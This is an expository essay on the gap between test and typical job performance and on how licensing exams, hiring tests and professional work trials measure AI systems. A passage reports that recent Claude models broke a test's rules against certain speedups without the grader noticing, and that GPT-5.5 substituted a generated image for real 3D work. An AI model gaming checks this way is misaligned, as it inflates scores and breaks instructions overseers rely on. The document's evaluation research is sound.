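People usually know when they are taking a test, and they try harder. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli drew attention to this in a 1988 study of supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance from the speeds that checkout computers recorded during ordinary work. To measure maximum performance, they timed the cashiers on standard loads of groceries and asked them to do their best. The two speeds correlated only .14 among new cashiers and .32 among experienced ones, so the fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest on an ordinary day.

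In a test of maximum performance, people know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to try hard, and the test is short enough for them to keep up the effort. Almost every work-sample test meets all three conditions. Supervisors' ratings usually reflect months of work in which none of these conditions holds throughout.

In an experiment on the effect of observation, Klehe and Anderson (*Working Hard and Working Smart*) asked students to look up computer products on two retailers' websites and record the prices, a job dull enough that eight people left early. The students worked alone for about 45 minutes. An experimenter then came in and watched for five minutes, saying, if asked, that it was just a check on how they were doing, and afterward the students worked alone again. The results cover 138 people.

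| | Alone, before | Watched | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Share of time on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Efficiency of search method (higher is better) | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

Output was about 29% higher when the students were observed than the average of the two unobserved periods, because they spent more of their time working and worked faster. They did not find better methods, and their searches were, if anything, slightly less efficient.

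Observation changed the ranking of the students less than the cashier study would suggest. Speed under observation correlated .65 with speed beforehand and .49 with speed afterwards. Correcting for the unreliability of the measures raises these figures to about .90 and .72. The experiment used the same task throughout and lasted only an afternoon, so other differences between a test and a job had little chance to affect the results, and changes in effort over months could not be measured.

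Pooled across studies, the correlation between typical and maximum performance is about .42. If that figure is right, a test that measured maximum performance perfectly, and nothing else, would have a validity of .42 for predicting typical performance. The average validity of work samples, .33, is not far below that. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, suggest that the mismatch between maximum performance in the test and typical performance on the job may partly explain why so few hiring tests in general account for more than a quarter of the variance in performance.

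The figure of .42 is uncertain, however. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) quotes Sackett's own assessment that few studies had measured the relationship properly. Many studies compared a test of one skill with ratings of another, or measured the two kinds of performance at different times. These differences lower the correlation even if observation has no effect.

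Klehe and Latham tried to avoid these problems in a study of 167 business students. Classmates anonymously rated each student's teamwork on the same 13 behaviours under typical conditions and over five days that approximated maximum performance. The researchers also had measures of the students' ability and, for 79 of them, interview answers about how they had behaved in teams and how they would behave in future. Ability predicted both typical and maximum performance, but motivation, as measured in the interviews, predicted only typical performance.

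A short test under observation measures ability well but misses much of what separates two equally able people at work. *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007) reports a more extreme result from 96 programmers and 181 cash-vault employees, whose mental ability was related to their maximum performance but not to their typical performance. Effort is an explanation for this gap in people, but it may not apply to AI systems that suspect they are being tested.

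### Coaching and practice

Candidates can also raise their scores by learning about the test. In a 1974 study that Smith describes, Petty worked with 100 officer cadets on leaderless group discussions, in which assessors watch a group with no appointed leader tackle a problem. Some cadets heard a 15-minute lecture about this kind of exercise. Several days later, the cadets met in groups of four to plan an attack. Observers rated those who had heard the lecture higher on all three scales, including overall effectiveness. Taking part in an earlier discussion made no difference on average, although it changed how much the lecture affected the ratings for overall effectiveness.

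A 15-minute lecture is unlikely to make someone a much better officer. Most of the gain probably came from knowing what the observers wanted to see and would not have lasted into the job.

Practice is harder to judge, because it can improve the skill itself. A mechanic who repairs ten gearboxes before a gearbox test will score higher and also be better at repairing gearboxes. Testers can check whether training has improved more than the test score by adding a task that the training did not cover. Moses and Ritchie did this in 1976 with 90 supervisors who had taken a course in handling problems with staff and 93 similar supervisors who had not. Each supervisor role-played two conversations on subjects from the course, absence and a complaint of discrimination, and one about a suspected theft, which the course had not covered. The trained group did better on all three. This suggests that they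 had learned something general, though they may also have become used to role-playing.

The format of a test probably affects how much coaching can help. Weekley, Hawkes and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Low-Fidelity Simulations* that written simulations are no more open to coaching, cheating and retesting effects than many other kinds of test. A hands-on test with only three or four tasks should be easier to prepare for than a questionnaire with 50 situations, because a former candidate can describe the whole test to a future one.

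### Candidates who do not know the job yet

Ordinary work samples suit only applicants who already know the job. They are of little use to an employer that plans to train new hires, because that employer wants to know what applicants will be able to do after training.

Trainability tests are designed for this situation. An instructor teaches the applicant a task from the job in a standard way and answers questions. The applicant then does the task alone, while the instructor records the performance and rates how well the applicant is likely to do in training. Smith summarises a 1979 review in which Robertson and Downs found 24 validity coefficients for such tests across 16 studies. Twenty were statistically significant, and ten were above .50.

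These are high figures for any hiring method, but most of the studies used success in training as the criterion. A short lesson followed by a test closely resembles a training course, and is less like the years of work that follow. Results also vary between jobs. When Robertson and Mindel tried trainability tests in six crafts in 1980, scores correlated significantly with performance after three weeks of training in only three of the crafts. The tests are expensive to run, and employers have to redesign and revalidate them as jobs change.

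Even so, they can be worth the cost if training is expensive enough. In 1979, Reilly and Manese studied a 40-to-60-hour course for telephone switching repairers that covered a sample of the full six-month course. People who scored higher on its tests finished the full course sooner. The full course cost $25,000 per trainee, so identifying slow learners early could save a lot of money.

A study of US Navy recruits suggests that the predictions may not last. In 1975, Siegel and Bergman worked with 99 recruits who had failed the written test for the school that trained machinist's mates. They taught the recruits six parts of the job, such as cutting gaskets and reading meters, in sessions of 15 to 30 minutes. They then tested what the recruits had learned and sent them to the fleet. Later they gave those they could still reach seven practical and knowledge tests based on the job.

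After nine months, with 54 recruits available, the trainability scores significantly predicted results on three of the seven tests, and the Navy's written tests predicted two. After 18 months, with 34 available, the trainability scores predicted none of the seven and the written tests predicted six. Siegel and Bergman's explanation was that specific training helps people get started, while continued success depends more on general ability.

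The nine-month result is weak evidence for trainability tests. Siegel and Bergman chose the three training scores that correlated best with the outcome and then measured how well those same three predicted it, which exaggerates their accuracy. But this flaw cannot explain why the scores failed at 18 months, since it would have made them look better then too. The written tests succeeded even though all these recruits had failed them and so had a narrow range of scores. With only 34 people, the reversal could still be partly due to chance. A larger study by Siegel in 1983 used commanding officers' ratings as the criterion and again found better predictions at nine months than at 18.

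A work sample's predictions inevitably lose some accuracy over time because people's relative performance changes. Cascio and Aguinis describe a 1990 study by Deadrick and Madigan, who recorded the weekly output of sewing machine operators. The work was routine and conditions were stable, yet the correlation between operators' output in two months fell as the months got further apart. Even a perfect measure of the operators' first-month performance would therefore have predicted their performance less accurately with each later month.

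### Inflation and noise

Observation and coaching inflate scores without a matching improvement at work. A small number of tasks and disagreement between raters add noise, which raises some candidates' scores and lowers others'. The exercise effect can also add noise if an employer treats a rating from one exercise as a measure of a general trait. The decline in validity over time is neither inflation nor noise, since the original score may have accurately measured what the person could do at the time.

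Inflation is easy to miss in a validity study because raising everyone's score by the same amount leaves the validity coefficient unchanged, as in the invented trials of bookkeepers and paralegals. But it can mislead an employer who sets a minimum standard. Suppose a retailer needs 0.80 correct prices per minute from the people in Klehe and Anderson's experiment. The average student meets that standard while the experimenter is watching, at 0.87, but misses it before and afterwards. Giving the students more products to look up under the same supervision would measure their supervised performance more precisely without showing how they perform unsupervised.

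Coaching does more harm to a ranking, because some candidates get it and others don't. An uncoached candidate can lose the job to a less able one who has heard how the test works.

Noise, by contrast, lowers the validity coefficient, so a validity study will reflect it, and adding tasks reduces it. It doesn't change the average score of a whole group of applicants, but employers hire the top scorers, who are more likely than the rest to have been lucky. The reliability of three exercises at the doctors' selection centre was estimated at .51, so an applicant who scores one standard deviation above average on them can expect to score only about half a standard deviation above average on three new ones. The people an employer picks will therefore tend to be less able than their scores suggest, even if nobody coached them and the test was no easier than the job.

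## Licensing and hiring tests given to AI systems

Licensing boards and employers have already written many tests of whether someone can do a job, so researchers who want to test AI often start with those. The scores are easy to understand and can usually be compared with people's results. But the evidence on what these tests predict comes entirely from people, and an AI system may do the job very differently from a person with the same score.

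### Expert ratings of occupational tests

In July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, the OECD asked 12 computer scientists whether AI could do 13 tasks from German and American tests that certify or license workers. Kalamova describes the study in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*. The tasks came from six occupations, including nursing, cosmetology and metalwork. No AI system attempted them. Instead, the experts rated their confidence for each task from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") to 100% ("Yes, AI can do it"). They could count techniques that had worked only in research settings, and they judged the finished product, regardless of whether AI would work the way a person does.

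The 12 experts' average confidence that AI could do a task ranged from 10% to 92% across the 13 tasks. It was much higher for a dental assistant's tasks, which relied on retrieving information, than for tasks that needed precise hand movements. Kalamova reports a consensus that AI could do four of the tasks and couldn't do five, but this only required seven experts to agree. One expert's average confidence across all the tasks was 30%, and another's was 73%.

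The experts tended to give higher ratings to tasks with short descriptions. One task asked for a 3D computer model of an object without saying whether it was a cup or a car. They had 35% confidence that AI could do a manicure, which the test described briefly, and 19% for a chemical hair-waving treatment, which it described at length. A manicure may also be easier for a robot, and 13 tasks are too few to tell whether the length of the description or the difficulty of the task explains the ratings. The experts also filled gaps in the descriptions with their own assumptions. Some tasks looked feasible for a specialised machine that would cost more than the worker, but not for a general-purpose system.

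A second survey that September asked the same group to rate AI on individual capabilities, such as dexterity and logical reasoning, that nine of the tasks required. Many respondents found the categories and the scale confusing, and the results only partly matched those of the first survey.

The OECD then stopped asking about whole tasks, and in June 2025 it released nine scales of AI capability, each with five levels, covering areas such as language, social interaction and creativity. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that work involves thousands of tasks, and that most of them draw on several abilities that may improve at different speeds. The paper treats tests written for people mainly as inspiration for new tests of AI, which the OECD planned to start developing in 2027. The OECD has since used the scales to build a measure of how exposed occupations are to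 AI. The 2022 study recorded what 12 experts believed, but it can't show whether they were right, because nobody gave the tests to an AI system.

### Licensing exams

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score of 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test-takers. Many American states use this exam to license lawyers. Half of the marks are for 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half are for six essays and two performance tests, in which candidates write an answer from materials they are given.

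Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, from the university of one of the researchers who ran the simulation, also put the model in the 90th percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could find no official source for that figure. It does fit an unofficial chart based on the February 2019 exam in Illinois, but most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so GPT-4 was 34 points above one median and 16 above the other. Martínez estimated its percentile against three other groups:

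| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| All first-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The original researchers reject this conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez's claim about the February group is well supported, and the overall July figure comes directly from a chart of actual scores. The lower two rows are less certain because they depend on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. Martínez's abstract also puts the overall figure for people who passed at the 48th percentile, not the 45th.

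The dispute matters little for licensing, because a board only needs to know whether a candidate passed. The differences between the columns are more informative. GPT-4 ranked far lower on the written half, which includes the performance tests, the part of the exam most like a work sample. Its written score is also less reliable, because Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found several problems with how the written answers had been graded.

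The exam was closed-book for people, but Martínez points out that GPT-4 in effect took it open-book, since its training had covered so much text. A model may even have seen the questions. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, cites a test in which the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from a programming competition website. The model regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021, but none of those published later. This shows how misleading a score on old questions can be, though it doesn't show that GPT-4 had memorised bar questions.

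Language models were also passing practice versions of American medical licensing exams by 2023. In both law and medicine, the exam is only one of several requirements. Most people who take the bar exam have finished law school, and new doctors spend years working under supervision. Because candidates also go through this training, the exams can test their knowledge without testing whether they can interview a client or notice that a patient is getting worse.

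### Hiring tests at AI companies

AI companies have tested their models on questions from their own hiring interviews. OpenAI used 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems from its interviews for research engineers to help judge whether its models could do AI research by themselves. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a technical report on a model released in 2024, GPT-4o answered 59.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. A version of the newer o1-preview without safety measures answered 80.4% correctly.

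On the coding problems, OpenAI reported results both for a single attempt and for 128 attempts, where a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. It allowed so many because the interview problems come with tests of the answer, so a candidate can check every attempt and submit one that passes. This makes a large difference. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts is:

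1 − .95¹²⁸ = .999

At work, this would help only when somebody had already written a reliable check for the right answer.

By April 2025, two later models, o3 and o4-mini, had near-perfect scores on the coding problems. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* also reports their results on tasks closer to the job. One test used real changes that OpenAI's staff had made to the company's code. The model received a description of each change and had to write the code for it, without seeing the tests used to grade it. In another test, PaperBench, models had to replicate 20 recent AI research papers from scratch.

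| Test | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Interview coding problems | near-perfect | near-perfect |
| Real code changes at OpenAI | 44% | 39% |
| Replicating research papers | 18% | 24% |

A company would probably make an offer to an applicant who solved every interview problem, and would be alarmed if that person then failed more than half of its routine code changes. The hidden tests explain some of the drop, and a score for human engineers on the same changes would make the comparison more reliable. OpenAI warns that interview problems take about an hour, while real research projects take from a month to more than a year. Its later card for GPT-5.2-Codex lists the code changes and PaperBench among its tests of AI self-improvement, but no longer includes the interview questions.

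Anthropic's take-home test for performance engineers is closer to a true work sample. Hume estimates that by May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better to hand the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's November 2025 launch announcement, claims that the new model scored higher within the two-hour limit than any human candidate ever had. Human applicants get one attempt, while the model's score, according to a footnote, came from running several attempts in parallel and selecting among them.

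Even one model can get very different scores on this test. Hume lists these results for Opus 4.5 in clock cycles, where fewer is better:

| How Opus 4.5 ran | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| One casual session, about equal to the best human result in two hours | 1,790 |
| Two hours in a scaffold that gives the model extra computation | 1,579 |
| 11.5 hours in that scaffold | 1,487 |
| Many hours in an improved scaffold | 1,363 |

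The last result uses 24% fewer cycles than the first. A score on this test therefore measures the combination of model, scaffold and computing budget, and a forecaster needs to know which combination an employer would use.

Opus 4.5 also had some help in the first session. After passing Hume's threshold, it stopped because it believed, as most people do, that it had reached a limit set by the chip's memory. Hume then told it how few cycles were possible, and after thinking for a while it found the trick that got past the limit. People at work rarely get such a hint from someone who already knows the answer.

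### Why a pass means less for a machine

A hiring test measures a few skills and leaves out many others the job needs, such as remembering past work, asking when something is unclear, and doing a task as well the fiftieth time as the first. Employers can leave these out because people who have the tested skills usually have enough of the others. A test validated on people depends on these skills occurring together.

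Validity studies can't measure how much a test depends on abilities that all applicants share. For example, a job may require remembering on Tuesday what a colleague said on Monday. If every applicant can do this, the ability can't correlate with their performance, and the validity coefficient would be the same whether or not the job required it. A language model, however, starts each session with no memory of the last one unless its scaffold supplies it.

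Other untested skills do vary between people, and a test can predict them indirectly. If coding skill has a correlation of .5 with skill at working with colleagues, an applicant two standard deviations above average at coding can be expected to be one above average at working with colleagues. That correlation describes people, so it can't be used to predict from an AI model's coding score how well the model works with others. A model can be far better than any applicant at coding and worse than all of them at working with others.

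Anthropic found one such gap in another test of performance engineering. Two versions of the test forbade certain ways of speeding up a program. The scaffold repeatedly prompted the model to consider whether it could do more, and recent Claude models often responded by breaking the rules. The grader did not detect the violations, so the scores were too high. Anthropic stopped treating those versions as reliable because they measured both skill and willingness to ignore instructions. Most employers assume that applicants will follow the instructions, and grade only the answer.

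Reliability also matters, and a model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Roig therefore gave most models a 570-question test of office computing tasks eight times and measured how much their scores varied. A licensing exam, which people usually take once, doesn't measure this variation.

An employer who expects an AI system to perform like a human with the same test score could underestimate it on long, repetitive work that is easy to check. People slacken when nobody is watching, as the students looking up prices did, and an AI system may not. It can also work overnight or make 128 attempts at a problem.

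### Whether a work sample assumes less

Defenders of work samples can reply that this is mainly a problem for exams. A multiple-choice question tests knowledge separately from the work that uses it, and the examiner has to assume that the candidate could do that work. A work sample makes the candidate do more of the work, so the examiner has less to assume.

The take-home test is a fair case for testing this reply because Hume worked hard to make it realistic, in ways that a bar exam question is not. Applicants used their own editors, with nobody watching. They had to understand an unfamiliar program before they could improve it, which typically took half of the two hours, and they could build their own tools for finding errors. In the first version, they also had to fix a bug before starting.

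The reply holds up for the work that the test covered. Opus 4.5 was as good at optimising code as its score suggested. In a separate exercise, it made a program run 252 times faster, and Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold improvement would take a person about eight hours. This also fits Hume's account of how the engineers' own work had moved on to other things.

In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic judged that the model could not fully replace even an entry-level researcher working remotely. It expected the model to fail at staying on course for several weeks, communicating and collaborating, and judging a situation broadly. Anthropic also surveyed 18 staff, most of them among the company's heaviest users of Claude for coding. Each had spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work. Two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats,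 but none thought it could do the whole job.

These are opinions about the model's work, and such opinions can be unreliable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a similar survey of 16 staff about the next model, Opus 4.6. The survey asked how likely the model was to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that the lowest probability staff could choose was "under 50%". Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but relied largely on other evidence.

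With people, the same take-home test also predicted performance on work it didn't include. For example, the top early applicant later got around a compiler bug that was not part of the exercise. Whatever made that person good at the test presumably helped with the bug as well. Claude could get the same score without being able to do the rest of an engineer's work.

The reply also became weaker as Hume revised the test. The second version, on which Opus 4.5 matched the best applicant, put more weight on clever insights and less on debugging, which Hume says is part of the work the engineers still do. Even the first version gave everyone a clear goal, all the materials they needed and an automatic score, as almost any test that fits into an afternoon must. A more realistic test can include more of the job's tasks, but it can't show whether a candidate would remember a decision from last month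 or ask a colleague what a vague request meant.

The difference between human and AI candidates is clearest in Hume's replacement test, which consists of puzzles in an unusual instruction set. The puzzles look little like the job, but early scores matched the quality of applicants' past work, and one of Hume's most capable colleagues beat every applicant. The puzzles can work as a hiring test because people who solve them also have the other skills the job requires. If a later Claude model solves them, a forecaster will learn less about whether it can do the engineers' job than from the realistic test that Hume had to retire.

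## Trials that grade AI against professionals' work

Since 2025, several groups have built new work trials for AI systems and graded the results against professionals' work. One weakness of licensing exams and hiring tests is that they leave out skills every human applicant has. Grading finished work covers those skills too, so an AI system loses marks if it delivers a corrupt file or stops halfway through the brief.

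Three such trials are GDPval, from OpenAI; the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI; and APEX-Agents, from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to build tests for AI. Results for the same model can differ widely between trials. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports that the model's work equalled or beat a professional's in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. The same model produced acceptable work for 6.3% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026).

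### How the designers chose the tasks

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started from occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they selected the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. To identify digital occupations, they had GPT-4o label each of an occupation's O\*NET tasks as digital or not, weighted the tasks by importance, frequency and relevance, and kept occupations in which digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. This left 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year.

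Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, for a total of 1,320. At least three people reviewed every task. The process resembles the job analysis behind a good hiring test, except that the designers deliberately left out physical tasks and tasks that require proprietary software, personal data or communication with other people.

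For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) paid freelancers on Upwork an average of $41 for a sample of their past work, including the brief, the input files and the finished product. They collected 550 projects and, after checking them and adding some from other sources, ended up with 240. They excluded physical work, teamwork and projects that involve talking to the client. They also excluded anything that graders could not easily assess in a web viewer, such as back-end software, so the sample leans towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling.

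These projects are unusually realistic because most of them were paid jobs before they became test items. But they are hard to connect to occupations. Mazeika and colleagues found that O\*NET's categories suited freelance work poorly and used Upwork's instead, so a score on the index doesn't show which occupations' tasks an AI system can do.

APEX-Agents covers only investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals in those fields invented its 480 tasks, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review of all three trials for the research group Epoch AI. In one task, the AI decides whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law. The professionals also used language models to help make the tasks harder. An employer who made a hiring test harder in this way would end up with a sample of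 the hardest parts of the job, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how unrepresentative the tasks became.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 in 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects | 480 in banking, consulting and law |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Materials | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well |
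| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Written answer |
| Grader | Professionals in the occupation | Trained evaluators | AI model |
| Standard | As good as a professional's version, or better | A reasonable client would accept it | Facts listed in a rubric |

Half of the freelance projects took less than 11.5 hours, but a few took more than 100, which raised the average time.

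APEX-Agents deliberately includes irrelevant material. In the data breach task, the folders also hold material on an unrelated client and on privacy laws from outside Europe, and the candidate has to work out what matters. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index provide only the relevant material, so they don't test this sorting, which is part of most office jobs.

### One task from brief to verdict

In one of GDPval's public tasks, the model acts as a federal grant manager. According to Hua and colleagues, who examined the task in detail, the model has to produce a tool that grant reviewers can use to assess how risky an applicant is, and the tool has to work for every type of applicant. The brief lists the federal rules on grants as a source but includes no documents, so the model has to find the rules itself.

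The model gets one attempt from a single set of instructions. It can't ask the grant office what the office did last year or show anyone a draft. When it finishes, it submits its files to graders, who also have a professional's version of the tool.

A grader from the same occupation then sees the brief and the unlabeled versions, ranks them and explains the ranking in writing. At GDPval's launch, each model made three attempts at a task and three graders judged each attempt, which gave nine comparisons. Suppose the graders preferred the professional's version in six comparisons, preferred the model's in two and called one a tie. The model's rate of wins or ties on this task would be 3/9, or 33%.

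The task also has a public 54-point rubric covering headings, length, topics and citations. The rubric has no item on whether the tool works for every type of applicant, which the brief requires. It also requires a yes/no question on every topic, though the brief exempts conflicts of interest, so a model could lose points for following the brief. An expert comparing the two versions might notice both problems, but someone applying only the rubric would not.

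Hua and colleagues use this case to illustrate a four-field record that they want published for every such trial. The record lists the kind of work the task represents, the conditions under which the candidate does it, the product the candidate must leave for the next person, and the part of that product the score covers. The grant task represents design work. Its required product is the tool, and the expert comparison covers the whole tool.

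Comparing the last two fields shows what the score leaves out. Hua and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for anything that the brief or the trial's own claims require but nobody checks. The designer should fix such a gap or claim less. The rubric's two omissions are evaluation gaps. A real grant office would also need someone to approve the tool and file a record of the approval. The brief doesn't require this, so its absence is a scope boundary, which leaves the score sound but limits what it can show about grant management.

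### How far to trust the graders

GDPval's graders often disagreed, even though they spent an average of 109 minutes on a task the first time they saw it. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model, 0 if the grader preferred the professional and 0.5 for a tie, and measured agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if graders picked winners by tossing a coin.

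Disagreement on this scale makes a verdict on a single task unreliable, but averaging nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks cancels out much of it. Averaging would not remove a bias that graders shared, and they may have recognised some of the AI work, because OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

The Remote Labor Index reports much higher agreement, at 94.4%, although evaluators took only 11 minutes on average to judge projects that had taken a person days. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. The high figure says little about their reliability, though, because nearly everything failed. If two evaluators each passed 3% of projects completely at random, their expected agreement would be:

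.03² + .97² = .94

Agreement about the few projects that pass matters most, and overall agreement between evaluators can't show it. But Mazeika and colleagues audited every AI product marked as a success, which protects against overstating the score. They expect agreement to fall as AI work improves, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

The Center for AI Safety found that an AI grader, though cheaper than human evaluators, passed far too many projects from newer models. The grader opened the files in real applications and judged whether a client would accept them. The researchers set its threshold so that it passed about 3% of work from earlier models, in line with the human verdicts. With that threshold, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%.

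In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a picture of a redesigned bathroom from a 3D model. It instead made a good-looking picture with an image generator and delivered it alongside a crude, untextured 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes to notice the mismatch, so an AI judge that can't use the software reliably is likely to miss it. The AI judge still ranked the AI systems in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of .90. It could therefore help someone choose between systems, but it could mislead a firm that wanted to know whether any of them was good enough.

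GDPval's automated grader has a milder version of the problem. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and it did worse when grading OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI doesn't treat it as a full substitute for experts. APEX-Agents relies entirely on an AI grader, but that grader only checks whether an answer contains particular facts. Brand and Burnham consider this reasonable, and checking for facts is easier than judging whether a client would pay for a video.

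### Scores since launch

All three trials have seen large increases in a short time.

| | At launch in 2025 | February 2026 | Highest later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (Manus) | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| APEX-Agents | not yet launched | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |

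A GDPval score counts both wins and ties, so a model that equaled professionals would score above 50%. It would win half of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, and the ties would add to its score. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties, so it lost 26% of comparisons. By early 2026, experts were choosing the best model's work over the professional's more than twice as often as the reverse.

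GDPval may no longer be hard enough to distinguish between the strongest models. OpenAI's announcement of a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on other tests of professional work but not on GDPval. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, leaves its own versions of GDPval and APEX-Agents out of its main index, according to its description of its methods, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

Two features of GDPval could also have raised later models' scores without the models becoming more skilled. OpenAI published the briefs and files for the 220 tasks used in the launch results, so later models may have seen them in training. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of the public tasks are set at a time that is now in the past. One asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

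The launch scores on the Remote Labor Index were too low to rank the models. The best agent, Manus, scored the equivalent of six projects out of 240, and the worst scored the equivalent of two. The successes were also on cheaper projects. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991).

Fable 5's score of 15.8% is more precise, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points over 240 projects, so the rise since launch is far too large to be chance. The first published figure was slightly higher, at 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, and the score would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all the rest.

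The 75.5% score on APEX-Agents comes from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboard, which listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first by September 2026. The leaderboard links to version 1.1 of the tasks, and the 30% score predates that version, so some of the increase may come from changes to the test.

### Why the trials disagree about the same model

The evidence is mixed on whether task length explains the gap between 84.9% and 6.3%. The freelance projects took people four times as long on average, and within GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and steadily worse as tasks got longer. But within the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall with length, and if anything rose slightly. APEX-Agents is also evidence against length as the explanation, because its tasks take only two hours, yet in February 2026 its top score was less than half of GDPval's.

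The hours may also not be comparable. Brand and Burnham suggest that multimedia projects take people a long time because they involve many fiddly details. One project in the index, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, took a freelancer 60 hours. The average freelance project cost about $630 and the average GDPval task is worth about $390, a much smaller difference than in hours.

The type of output probably explains more. Most GDPval tasks require something to read, while most of the freelance projects require something to look at or listen to. The few projects that AI systems completed at launch included report writing, interactive charts, logos and sound editing, all areas where models were already strong. The failures included drawings made of basic shapes, a house that changed appearance from one view to the next, and videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.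 Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI products and missing parts in 36%.

Weak tools made visual work even harder. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux computers the agents used, so models had to use less capable alternatives. In another setup, the scaffold steered models towards a separate video generator that was bad at rendering text, so the score reflected the generator's weaknesses as well as the model's.

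The passing standards also differ. In GDPval, work that is usable but slightly worse than the professional's counts as a loss. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review a sample of GPT-5's losses, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". Some work of that kind could pass under the Remote Labor Index's wording, since evaluators judge whether it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's version and whether a client would accept it.

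The freelance standard is harsher on incomplete work, however. A client who orders a 3D model and five animations won't accept four good animations and a broken one. If an AI system made each of the six items acceptably 60% of the time, and the failures were independent, it would deliver the whole set only about 5% of the time (0.6⁶), even though it could make most of the items.

It is also unclear how well people would do on the Remote Labor Index. The score treats the original freelancer's work as the standard, so that person passes by definition. A second freelancer, working from the same files and unable to ask the client questions, would surely fail sometimes, especially on design work where taste matters. An automation rate of 15.8% should therefore not be compared with a human rate of 100%.

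To separate these causes, the same graders would have to apply the same standard to both sets of tasks. Without that comparison, the best explanation for most of the gap is that GDPval samples written office work and the Remote Labor Index samples multimedia production. Both can be realistic samples of different kinds of work, but their names don't indicate which kinds.

### The effect of scaffolds

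A work-sample test for people normally gives every candidate the same tools. This is harder in AI trials, because a scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) that suits one model may hold back another. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer with a mouse and keyboard, a difference of only two projects.

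Brand and Burnham also criticise the early runs of the index more generally, because agents had one hour in total for each project and little relevant software installed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, also mentions a spending limit of $30 per task. The research team replied that it had since installed more software and allowed much more time, and that these changes were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored just under 4%. This partly answers the criticism, because it shows that the first improvements did not reveal a large hidden ability in that model.

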